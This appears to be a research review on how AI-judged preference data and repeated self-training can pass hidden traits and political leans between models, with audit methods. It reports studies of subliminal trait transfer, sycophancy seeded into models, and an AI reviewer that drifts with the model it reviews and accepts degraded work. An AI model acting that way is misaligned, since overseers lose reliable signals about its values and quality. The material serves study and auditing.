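An AI judge usually writes none of the text it labels, so it influences training only by choosing winners. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those choices alone can pass on a trait. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, prompted to love cats, acted as the judge. Software measured how much the cat prompt raised the judge's probability for each sequence, then marked the sequence with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected.

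The researchers trained one student on these labels with DPO and another on the same pairs with the labels swapped. The table shows how each student's preference for the judge's favourite animal differed from a control student's, in points on the researchers' scale.

| Judge's favourite | Original labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 |
| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 |

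The two students trained on the same text, so the difference between them must come from the labels or from randomness in training. The difference was about 13 points for cats and lions.

An ordinary judge would probably have less influence, because it doesn't report exact probabilities and often compares only two answers instead of picking the extremes of five. When Magistrali and colleagues had the prompted judge read two sequences and name its preference, the effect didn't go in the expected direction. The student with the original labels showed the stronger preference on only 0–34% of questions, depending on the animal. This is the most realistic version of the test, and it gives little reason to think ordinary verdicts on neutral text pass on a judge's opinions.

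Human labels could in principle also carry traits. Researchers at Stanford University trained four small models with DPO on everyday conversations rated by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. Each model learned from about 600 preference pairs, none from conversations about values or controversial topics. The researchers compared the models' answers to international survey questions with the answers of people in each country.

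No model reliably matched its own raters' country better than the others. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the American and British models had an advantage of about 0.02 for their own country, while the Chilean and Mexican models had a disadvantage of 0.02 to 0.03. All four figures were compatible with zero. The models' writing styles differed slightly, but a classifier could barely tell the American model's text from the British model's. The test used 600 pairs and a model of only half a billion parameters, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

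### What this could mean for debates and critiques

Debates use ordinary language and often include arguments against a debater's own view, so they differ greatly from number sequences. Gisler and colleagues studied the most similar case. They prompted GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, then used an AI judge and keyword filters to remove paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the remaining paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a neutral model. When the original sentences instead attacked dolphins, for example as "vicious bullies", the increase was still 18.1 points.

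Opposing arguments in a transcript may therefore not cancel the influence of the model that wrote them. But only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the teacher model just reworded sentences. Gisler and colleagues note that opposing content might block transfer when a model expresses opinions, as it would in a debate.

No published study seems to have tested whether debates, critiques or compromises pass on a political lean after filtering, so applying these results to deliberation data is an inference. The inference is most plausible when the debaters, judge and student share a base model, as they can when a model trains on its own debates.

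To pass on a trait, the teacher must differ from the student as well as share its base model. The control students learned from unprompted copies of themselves and didn't develop a preference for owls. Likewise, if the debaters and the student already share a default opinion, the student has nothing new to imitate. The risk comes from whatever makes the debaters differ from the student, such as a persona, extra training or perhaps the arguments they have just read.

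Suppose a developer gives one debater the persona of a campaigner for open borders and has it debate immigration and mathematics. The developer then deletes the immigration debates and trains a fresh copy of the model on the campaigner's mathematics. The copy might become more favourable to immigration. If a debater with the persona of an immigration opponent wrote an equal share of the mathematics, the two influences might cancel out, but a judge biased towards one debater's style would upset the balance.

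Filtering would still remove the most obvious source of the lean, the explicit arguments, which probably influence a student more than hidden traces do. It also works better when the traces are partly visible. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a teacher model that favored the United Kingdom answered ordinary instructions, and software removed every answer that seemed to refer to the country. The preference still transferred, even to students with a different base model, but people and AI judges could often find hints of it in the remaining text.

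The filter could also introduce a signal of its own. If a debater's persona affects which of its mathematics debates mention politics, it also affects which ones the filter removes. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* raises this possibility for AI agents. In eight of ten conditions, the trait tended to be stronger in students when fewer of the teacher's examples had passed the filter. This pattern could be due to chance, but if it is real, the selection as a whole could carry the trait even if every remaining example looks harmless.

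## What happens when the process is repeated

Developers can use a trained model to write or judge the training data for its successor, so a bias from one round can carry over into the next. Over repeated rounds, rare answers can disappear by chance, which is the main cause of model collapse. If a judge chooses which answers the next model learns from, the judge's preference also shapes the training data in every round. Only this second effect pushes separate runs in the same direction. The experiments below cover repeated training on news articles, advice and images, and none started from debates, critiques or compromises.

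### How rare answers disappear

Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *Nature* in 2024. According to the summary in *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026), indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, and the rare parts of the original distribution vanish. One cause is that each new model learns from a finite sample of the previous model's output and can't learn an answer missing from that sample.

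Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, works this out for simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. If a form has probability $p$ and the next training set contains $M$ independent samples, the chance that the form is missing is

$$(1-p)^M$$

An argument that appears in 1% of answers would be missing from 37% of samples of 100 answers, but from only about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000. If each generation trains only on the previous one's output, an argument that is missing from one sample will not return in later generations.

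Riis also proves that the expected share of a form stays the same from one generation to the next, so runs in which an argument dies out are balanced by others in which it becomes more common. Suppose a model supports immigration in 60% of its answers and opposes it in the rest. After enough rounds of pure resampling, 60% of runs would end with a model that only supports it and 40% with a model that only opposes it. This loss of variety, listed in the opening section's table, would take a very long time. With 10,000 answers per round, an even split typically shifts by half a percentage point each round.

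The standard reply to fears of collapse is that developers don't have to throw away their old data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, describe work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues in which each generation trained on the original real data plus all the synthetic data so far. This prevented collapse in several kinds of generative model. Riis's equations suggest why. If new output makes up a share $\alpha$ of the training data, and $\mu$ is the current share of a form, the round adds a variance of

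$$\frac{\alpha^2\mu(1-\mu)}{M}$$

When equal batches accumulate, $\alpha$ is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4. The squares of these fractions never add up to more than about 0.64, so all the rounds together add less random variation than a single round of full replacement.

*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023) trained models from scratch on logical expressions and found that fresh real data slowed the damage from training on model output but couldn't stop it. However, *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses in which severe collapse depends on strong assumptions and the effect may be weaker in realistic training.

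A lean can also grow without a judge if the software always picks a model's most likely output. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) ran 13 rounds of training on a model's own text. With ordinary sampling, 14.5% of the text was toxic at both the start and the end. With beam search, which looks for the most probable text, the share fell to 11.5%. Non-toxic text was already more common, and beam search increased its share. Similarly, a model that supports immigration 60% of the time could support it every time if the software kept only its most likely answer.

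### How a judge adds a direction

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse a loop with three steps:

1. The current model writes $K$ answers to a prompt.
2. A judge picks one of them, with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the answer's score. For two answers, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.
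3. The next model trains to imitate the picks, and the loop starts again.

The training is plain SFT, and the model never sees a rejected answer. If it imitates the picks perfectly, the probability of an answer $x$ after round $t+1$ is

$$p_{t+1}(x) = K\,p_t(x)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_1) + \dots + w(x_{K-1})}\right]$$

where $w = e^{r}$ is the weight the judge gives an answer, and $x_1$ to $x_{K-1}$ are the rival answers. With many candidates, the denominator comes close to $K$ times the average of $e^r$ under the current model. The $K$s cancel, leaving

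$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Each round multiplies the probability of an answer by $e^{r}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. After $t$ rounds with the same judge, $p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. The optimum of KL-regularised preference optimization has the same form, with $e^{r/\beta}$ in place of $e^{t\,r}$. Ten rounds of picking and imitating therefore give the same distribution as preference optimization run to its optimum with $\beta = 0.1$.

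Suppose supportive answers about immigration score 0.2 more than opposing ones, and the model starts evenly split. Each round multiplies the odds of support by $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. Support rises to 55% after one round, 73% after five and 88% after ten. It never rises by more than about five points in a single round, so a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor could miss the drift.

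Using fewer candidates slows this down, because a judge can't pick a supportive answer when every candidate opposes immigration. With two candidates per prompt, support takes ten rounds to reach 73%, instead of five.

Variety disappears for a different reason than in model collapse. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

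where $r_*$ is the highest score available. The average can't rise above $e^{r_*}$, so the rises must shrink to nothing, and that can happen only if the variance does too. In the end, the model gives only answers with the top score. A bigger training set would prevent losses by chance, but it doesn't help here, since the proof already assumes unlimited data. Answers that tie for the top score keep their original proportions, so a judge that scored all supportive answers the same would leave the model with many ways of supporting immigration and none of opposing it.

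The result depends on the judge giving an answer the same score no matter how common it becomes. Riis studies other rules and finds that selecting text for quality, correctness or novelty can keep it richer than reusing it unfiltered does.

### What reference data guarantee

The developer can also mix the judge's picks with a fixed set of reference data in every round, such as human answers or answers from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ still ends up higher than in the reference data, but that the model can't move arbitrarily far from them. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of picks to reference data, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds

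$$-\ln\left(1-\lambda(K-1)\right)$$

This guarantee applies only when the picks make up less than $1/K$ of the training data, so with four candidates they must stay under a quarter. With two candidates and picks making up a third of the data, the limit is 0.69, which equals the divergence between a model that always supports immigration and an even split. The bound would therefore allow a completely one-sided model, although in this example support settles at about 51%.

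The table applies the same update rule to the immigration example, with a score gap of 0.2 and reference data that are evenly split.

| Training data in each round | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks from many candidates | 55% | 73% | 88% | 100% |
| Picks from two candidates | 52% | 62% | 73% | 100% |
| Picks from many candidates, added to all earlier data | 52% | 57% | 60% | 100%, extremely slowly |
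| Half picks from many candidates, half reference data | 52% | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Nine-tenths picks from many candidates, one-tenth reference data | 54% | 67% | 75% | 79% |

Accumulating data protects well against random loss, but it only delays the drift caused by a biased judge. That delay may be enough in practice, since it would take tens of thousands of rounds to reach 88%. Keeping a constant share of reference data limits the drift, and the limit depends heavily on the size of that share.

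The experiments in the same paper used images and toy data. In one, the researchers repeatedly trained an image model on those of its own pictures that a classifier had labelled with high confidence. This selection didn't target any type of picture, but the classifier was more confident about some types than others, and the mix grew steadily more uneven. The mix stayed roughly even when only one-third of the training data were selected this way and two-thirds were real pictures. If an AI judge prefers a style that one side of a debate uses more, the effect of that preference could compound in the same way.

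### Ten generations of GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested whether repeated training would shift the political leaning of text written by GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They first trained it on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. This model, generation 0, then continued passages from those articles, and its continuations became the training data for generation 1. The researchers repeated this up to generation 10 and used a classifier to label the political leaning of each generated article.

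Right-leaning articles made up 53.7% of generation 0's output, although the training data were balanced. The share peaked at 67.6% in generation 6 and then levelled off. The share of centrist articles stayed fairly stable, so the additional right-leaning articles mostly replaced left-leaning ones. One source article discussed why Donald Trump would find it hard to retreat on immigration and used the term "undocumented immigrants". In generation 0's version, this became "illegal immigrants", and by generation 4 the text included praise for the president as "a man of action".

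This loop had no judge, but the software always took the model's most likely continuation, which could have amplified an existing bias, as beam search did in *Data Feedback Loops*. The original GPT-2 already produced mostly right-leaning and centrist output, and almost none that leaned left.

The text also became incoherent. By generation 10, the immigration article was mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% probability of being right-leaning, so the later political scores don't mean much. The 66 models come from six series of eleven, one run for each set-up, so the study can't show how much the result would vary by chance.

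Keeping a random 10% of the real articles in each round prevented the collapse in quality, and right-leaning articles ended at 41.9%. Accumulating all earlier data gave 42.7%. A second experiment also preserved real articles but started from centrist ones only. Text quality held up, but centrist output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. The researchers call this bias amplification, but the model may simply have been learning its reference data more thoroughly, since every preserved article was centrist. Either way, reference data keep a model near their own political lean, which depends on who chose them.

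Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that political bias and collapse have different mechanisms, because each was linked to changes in different neurons. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 were linked to bias and 1,033 to text quality, with 389 linked to both. Two unrelated sets of those sizes would share about 364 by chance. The figures are consistent with the two effects being independent, but they don't show that the model separates them.

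### When the users change too

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, added feedback from users. If a model serves one group worse, that group may stop using it and contribute fewer prompts to the next round. The researchers simulated this by cutting left-leaning news articles' share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three generations. In each generation, the model wrote continuations for 5,000 prompts and then trained on them. In some runs, each generation continued training the previous model, and in others it restarted from the base model. The table shows the share of right-leaning continuations by Llama 3.1 8B on a balanced test set.

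| Training | Generation 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued, on the model's own text | 55.9% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 71.4% |
| Continued, on real articles | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Restarted, on the previous model's text | 55.9% | 62.2% | 64.8% | 64.9% |
| Restarted, on real articles | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.0% | 60.9% |

The rows for real articles show the effect of the changing mix of prompts alone. The model's own text added about 12 points to that when training continued and 4 points when it restarted. Even with restarts, the data still passed the lean from one generation to the next. Accumulating old data slowed the rise in this task but didn't stop it.

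Most of the effect occurred without any change in what users asked. With Llama 2, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 71% when the researchers reused the same prompts every time, and to 74% when the mix of prompts changed.

These models sampled their training text in the ordinary way, which should cause no average shift according to resampling theory, and no judge chose between answers. The measured shift could come from imperfect imitation. It could also come from the test, which used each model's single most likely continuation, so a small change in probabilities can flip many of the outputs. The real shift in what the models would say to users may therefore be smaller than the shift in the table.

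A preliminary experiment with DPO is closer to using an AI judge. The researchers built preference pairs by scoring answers only for coherence. Over three generations, the right-leaning share went from 63.1% to 61.3% with continued training, and text quality improved. This fits the theory, in which selection adds a political direction only if the score is related to politics. But this was a single small test, and coherence is a much narrower criterion than most judges use.

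### Traits that persist without growing

The best evidence that drift does not automatically compound comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, sycophancy or contempt for humanity, and then trained each generation on its predecessor's answers. GPT-4o-mini scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100, and they counted a rise of at least 15 points by the fourth cycle or later as amplification.

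When each cycle of SFT restarted from the original model, traits usually faded or stayed the same. With enough data, one trait persisted for 20 cycles without growing. Growth was fragile when it occurred. For example, superstitious optimism grew in a model seeded with 24 examples, but with 26 it fell nearly to zero by the sixth cycle. When the models trained on free-form documents instead of chat answers, traits grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

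DPO gave a different result. The researchers marked answers from the latest model as chosen and answers from the original model as rejected, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. Traits grew reliably when each cycle continued from the last model, in some runs to an extreme, but mostly didn't grow when each cycle restarted from the original model.

These results agree fairly well with the theory. SFT without selection passes a trait on without favouring it, while the DPO labels favoured the trait in every round. The formula also shows why restarting matters so much for preference optimization. If each round starts from the same model, with the same judge and the same $\beta$, the optimum doesn't change. An evenly split model with a score gap of 0.2 and $\beta = 1$ would reach 55% in every round.

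Roe and colleagues add that amplification usually damaged the writing, so a developer would notice the problem. The most superstitious models wrote little besides lucky emojis. Political drift is harder to notice this way, because a model can go from supporting immigration in 50% of its answers to 73% without writing a strange sentence. A steady rise of one point per cycle would also have stayed below the study's threshold for more than a dozen cycles.

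### Several models feeding each other

Models from different developers also train on each other's text. Zhang and colleagues analyse two models that each train on real data, their own output and the other's, with separate judges choosing some of the material. If both use enough real data, the pair settles at a stable point. The distance between that point and what real data alone would produce is at most proportional to the share of synthetic data. The proof relies on mathematical conditions that large neural networks don't strictly meet.

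More surprisingly, extra selection can make a model worse by its own judge's standard. With one model, selecting more answers that the judge scores highly raises the average score, but with two, the selected answers also change the other model, whose output then becomes training data for the first. Suppose the first model's judge favours answers that support immigration, and those answers are also more formal. If the second model responds to formal text by writing more against immigration, and the first trains on a lot of that writing, the first could end up less supportive than before.

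The researchers demonstrated the effect with two image models, one whose judge preferred warm colours and one whose judge preferred cool colours. They added 2,000 selected images per round for the warm-colour model. The extra images raised that model's score when at most 30% of its synthetic data came from the cool-colour model, but lowered it in a setting where the share was larger.

The test with language models used two copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One summarised long articles, the other paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other's task. Their scores on their own tasks barely changed. So there is evidence that selection can backfire between image models, but not yet between language models, and neither test involved opinions.

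Training partly on another model's text can also weaken a political lean. In a small test by Wang, Cai and colleagues, Qwen trained on a mix of its own text and Llama's. When half the text was its own, right-leaning output kept rising, though more slowly. When the share of its own text was smaller, apparently a fifth, right-leaning output rose from 60% to 70% in the first generation of continued training, then fell to 67%. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) also argues for training on the combined output of dissimilar models, with tests on two old model families, GPT-2 and OPT. Combining models would help less if they all shared the same political lean.

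### How closely real development resembles these loops

Current practice partly resembles these experiments. Roe and colleagues note that earlier models often write or rank the candidate answers used in preference training, and that companies update deployed models using new preference data. Anthropic also uses Claude to write and grade material for later versions, as described in the section on self-critique. But developers also change the data, the judge and the base model, while most of the experiments keep at least two of these fixed.

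If fresh human data made up a constant share of every round, the drift would eventually level off. In the immigration example, it levels off at 55% when human data are half the total and at 79% when they are a tenth. This assumes that the data really are human. If the "human" answers include text from earlier models, the reference shifts along with the model. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) considers the case in which real data keep arriving but developers can't reliably separate them from synthetic data.

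Changing judges helps only if their preferences differ. When the judge changes from round to round, the score gaps add up:

$$\ln\frac{p_T(\text{support})}{p_T(\text{oppose})} = \ln\frac{p_0(\text{support})}{p_0(\text{oppose})} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta r_t$$

where $\Delta r_t$ is the lead that round $t$'s judge gives to supportive answers. Ten judges with a gap of 0.2 in the same direction give 88% support. If the gaps were the same size but each judge's direction were random, they would typically leave a split of about 65 to 35, and it could go either way. Judges from related models are more likely to resemble the first case. Using the latest model as the judge could be worse still. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) points out that such a reviewer can drift with the model it reviews and accept degraded work as good. If the gap started at 0.2 and grew by 10% each round, support would reach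 96% after ten rounds.

Starting from a new base model removes the effects of earlier training on the weights, but not on the data. If the developer trains the new model on answers that the old one wrote, the bias carries over, as it did in the restarted Llama runs. If the new model writes its own candidates and an independent judge labels them, the bias stops compounding and only the effect of a single round remains. That effect can still be large, since one round at $\beta = 0.1$ already has the effect of ten.

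## How to detect drift and trace it to the data

Drift can build up in small steps, so an audit needs a fixed reference, normally the model before any training on deliberation data. The audit can begin with the data, continue with measurements during training, and end with a search for the cause of any shift. Researchers tested the tools below on ordinary chat and preference data, or on faults they planted, so the accuracy figures may not hold for debates, critiques and compromises.

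### Inspecting the data before training

The easiest check is to count which side wins. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples whose text resembled their test questions, then classified the stances of those examples the same way they classified those of model answers. In preference data, the count should include only pairs whose two answers take different stances. Suppose a debate dataset contains 120 such pairs about immigration, and the supportive answer won 78 of them. If both sides were equally likely to win, the count would fall between 50 and 70 about 95% of the time, so 78 is good evidence of a tilt. But pairs from the same debate often share a text, so real debate data would need a wider margin. The count also can't show why the supportive answers won, which may simply be because they were better written.

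Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, look for the reasons behind the labels. Constitutional AI turns principles into labels, and their method works backwards from labels to principles:

1. A language model reads each pair with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. Software groups similar principles together.
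3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and software counts how often the principle agrees with the label.
5. Software drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keeps the best of the rest.

To test the recovered principles, a judge relabels pairs using only those principles. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the human labels in a dataset, so that the worse answer usually won. A judge with the recovered principles agreed with 61% of the reversed labels, compared with 34% for a judge without them. The researchers also tested specific principles for bias. The principle of prioritizing neutrality over information matched 58% of the labels it applied to in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics, but 41% in a dataset of general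 chat.

The recovered principles can explain little of the real data. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (Henneking and Beger, 2025) improved the method, and the resulting principles reproduced 94% of labels on synthetic data made from known principles. They reproduced 61% on ordinary pairs about harmlessness, where irrelevant principles such as preferring cats to dogs reproduced 57%. The paper also reports that the original method produced principles too narrow to be useful, including one about a user's interest in a particular hot sauce.

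The method has other limits when applied to deliberation data. If only 4% of pairs concern immigration, the 10% threshold would discard any principle about it, so a developer would have to run the method on those pairs separately. The method is also hard to test when the model applying the principles would match the labels without them, as it probably would if a similar model had produced the labels. Findeis and colleagues also acknowledge that a principle that fits the labels need not be the one the annotators used. For example, "Prefer the more compassionate answer" and "prefer the answer that supports immigration" might fit the same labels equally well.

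If the developer has trained a reward model, a regression can estimate what it rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo mark each answer in 160,800 pairs for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive sentiment. They then fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_\tau \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for text $t$, $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two texts in pair $i$ have in common. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the feature imprint, the extra reward for having the feature when the others stay fixed. Training on the dataset raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. Even so, the trained reward model still preferred the answer that people had rejected in 26% of pairs.

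A developer could add "supports immigration" as a feature and see whether its imprint grows. But Revel and colleagues remove any feature that the other features predict too well. If nearly all the supportive answers were also the eloquent ones, the method might drop one of the two features without showing which one raised the reward model's scores.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a dataset would teach a model before training on it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into features that often match recognisable concepts, to measure which groups of features were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO to see what changed. Across the whole dataset, their predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed.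 Predictions about particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%, partly because each kind often made up about 0.1% of the data. Debates about immigration could be just as rare in a large mixed dataset.

Predictions about values are harder to interpret. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, predicted how DPO would change the values of OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741, but most of the change came from the model refusing less often. A longer account of the work, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes the results across several models as somewhat inconclusive. It also warns that the predictions only rank values against each other, so they might show that support for immigration will rise relative to support for gun control, but not whether it will rise at all.

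### How many answers a checkpoint needs

Checkpoints should be closest together at the start of training because stances can shift early. Bhatia and colleagues saw a rise in neutral answers that was nearly complete after 9% of the SFT steps, so ten evenly spaced checkpoints would have missed it.

Each checkpoint also needs enough answers. To detect a change in support from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number of independent answers per checkpoint is roughly

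$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of this size. For a move from 50% to 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 answers.

Answers to the same question are correlated, because some questions draw supportive answers nearly every time. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of answers is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be if they were independent. For five answers per question and an assumed correlation of 0.5, that is three times as many.

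| Change in support | Independent answers per checkpoint | Five answers per question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 | 4,680 |
| 50% to 60% | 384 | 1,150 |

Asking the same questions at both checkpoints can recover much of this loss, because a question that always draws support adds nothing to the difference between them. This doesn't help if the answers to some questions change a lot and the answers to others don't change at all. The developer then needs more questions rather than more answers to each.

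Bhatia and colleagues collected 250 answers per topic at each checkpoint. By this formula, that is enough to detect a change of about 12 points if the answers are independent, or about 21 points with the assumed clustering. Their precision was probably better than these figures suggest, because they used the same questions throughout and recorded probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. Still, a drift of three points per round would be well below what such a test can reliably detect.

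Collecting more answers from one trained model can't show whether a second training run would produce the same shift. If support varies across identical runs with a standard deviation of four points, detecting an average difference of five points between two kinds of training would take about a dozen runs of each. Many of the training experiments described so far had only one run of each.

### Tracing a shift to particular examples

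Once a shift has appeared, a developer can try to find the examples responsible. Influence functions estimate how much a behaviour would change if one training example counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla_\theta \phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $\phi$ is the behaviour, such as the probability of a supportive answer, and $L(z)$ is the training loss on example $z$. The two gradients describe how $\phi$ and $L(z)$ would respond to small changes in the parameters $\theta$. The Hessian $H$ describes the curvature of the loss around the trained model. A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight in training would make a supportive answer more likely.

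Li and colleagues adapted this to each kind of training, using the imitation loss for SFT, the DPO loss for DPO and the reward model's loss for PPO. Their PPO scores therefore measure how much each example influenced the reward model. The scores for hand-picked harmful examples mostly matched what people would expect. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining would be a stronger test.

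A cheaper approach compares activations. Researchers obtain a persona vector, according to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), by contrasting a model's activations when a prompt tells it to show a trait with those when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait. For immigration, a developer could have the model argue for and against, then subtract one average from the other. With $v$ as that vector, the projection difference of a training example is

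$$v^\top\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right]$$

where $a$ stands for the model's average activations, $y$ is the training answer to prompt $x$, and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Subtracting the second term matters because an answer the model would already write has little to teach it. Lambert notes that this score can flag examples that ordinary text filters miss.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on datasets where half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice. They removed the examples with the highest scores, retrained the model and measured how malicious it became. A hybrid that computes influence on a vector like $v$ worked best. The projection difference took 142 seconds per 1,000 examples, while influence functions took nearly 20 minutes. It did well when the training data resembled the test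 questions, but was less reliable when the bad examples were flawed mathematics solutions. On those, an even simpler score that leaves out $y'$ sometimes failed completely. Debates about housing or wages that shift a model's view of immigration could cause a similar problem.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports the best result on a fault that nobody planted. After DPO, OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests that it had refused before. The researchers took the difference in activations between the new and old responses, then looked for preference pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Removing the 30,000 closest matches from the 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels instead cut it by 78%. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out the answers from the worst four cut the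 behaviour by 84%. Developers who mix models in debates could run the same check if they recorded which model wrote each text.

### When removing the examples changes nothing

Political leanings may not be traceable to particular examples. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours that appeared, including a liberal lean and a habit of presenting both sides. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained. This worked about as well as removing examples at random for most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean, with refusal the main exception.

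The ranking methods can identify harmful training examples. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, an AI judge asked to pick out the 6,000 worst found 97% of the bad ones, and removing its picks eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. Influence functions found 71%, and removing their picks left most of the misbehaviour in place. They performed much better in Kowal and colleagues' tests.

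A model trained only on coding problems also developed the liberal lean. Rosser and Lee think the lean may already have been part of an assistant persona that the model learned before fine-tuning, and that almost any assistant data could bring it out. Alternatively, the signal could be spread thinly over all the examples, as in subliminal learning. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned with a short LoRA run and scored only 100 answers per behaviour, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of filtering.

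Larger cuts to the training data can change a model's values. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that OLMo became more safety-minded when trained on only the more safety-minded half of a chat dataset than when trained on all of it. It also points out that attribution scores always rank some example first, even if none matters much. A ranked list alone is therefore weak evidence of a cause. Retraining without the top examples and comparing the result with random removal is a much better test.

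Failing to find a trace doesn't rule out the data as the cause of drift. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes that testing an attribution method requires knowing which training examples caused a behavior, and this isn't known for real datasets. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the way researchers generated the training data and trained the model affected how easily they could read a planted trait from its activations.

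### Controls that isolate the deliberation

Comparing whole training runs avoids having to find the specific examples that caused the drift. Each control below changes one part of the process and keeps the prompts, the amount of data and the training settings the same.

| Control | What a difference from the full process points to | Main complication |
|---|---|---|
| Copies answer the same prompts without discussion | The exchange of arguments | The number of answers and the voting rule must also match |
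| People label the same pairs | The AI judge's preferences, relative to those people | The people may share a bias of their own |
| Labels shuffled at random | Everything the labels teach | This includes legitimate lessons about quality |
| A student from another model family | Hidden traces that need a shared base model | The other student may start with different stances |
| Unrelated data, such as coding | The deliberation data as a whole | Even coding answers can carry a writer's traits |

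Without the voting rule in the first row, a developer could blame the discussion for a lean that the vote had enlarged.

Controls are more informative in combination. In this invented example, support for immigration starts at 50%, and the figures are averages over many runs.

| | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| With discussion | 62% | 55% |
| Without discussion | 58% | 54% |

Discussion adds four points when an AI judge labels the answers but only one when people label them. Perhaps the debates made supportive answers longer, and only the AI judge favored longer answers. A developer who ran only the top row would attribute seven points to the judge and would not learn that discussion had increased the effect of the judge's bias.

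Shuffling the labels tests something different in DPO than in SFT. In DPO, choosing the preferred answer in each pair at random removes any consistent preference, so any remaining shift must come from the training process or from chance. In SFT, shuffling produces a random sample of the candidate answers. If 80% of the candidates support immigration, about 80% of the training set will too, and the resulting shift shows the effect of the discussion before any judging. A developer can preserve the training signal about quality by shuffling only the mixed pairs.

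Reversing the labels gives a larger contrast than shuffling them. In the experiment with cat-loving judges described earlier, the student's preference moved, relative to a control, by +5.5 points with the original labels and by −7.9 with the reversed ones. Half the difference, 6.7 points, estimates the effect of the labels. Half the sum, −1.2 points, estimates the shift common to both runs. These estimates assume that the two effects add, which Bhatia and colleagues' SimPO results give some reason to doubt.

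A student from another family is the hardest control to interpret. If it drifts as far as the original student, the cause is probably visible in the text. If it drifts less, the data could contain a hidden signal that affects only the original student, but a model that starts at 90% support also has little room to move further. Training each student on neutral data too and comparing the changes removes some of this ambiguity.

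### Errors that look like drift

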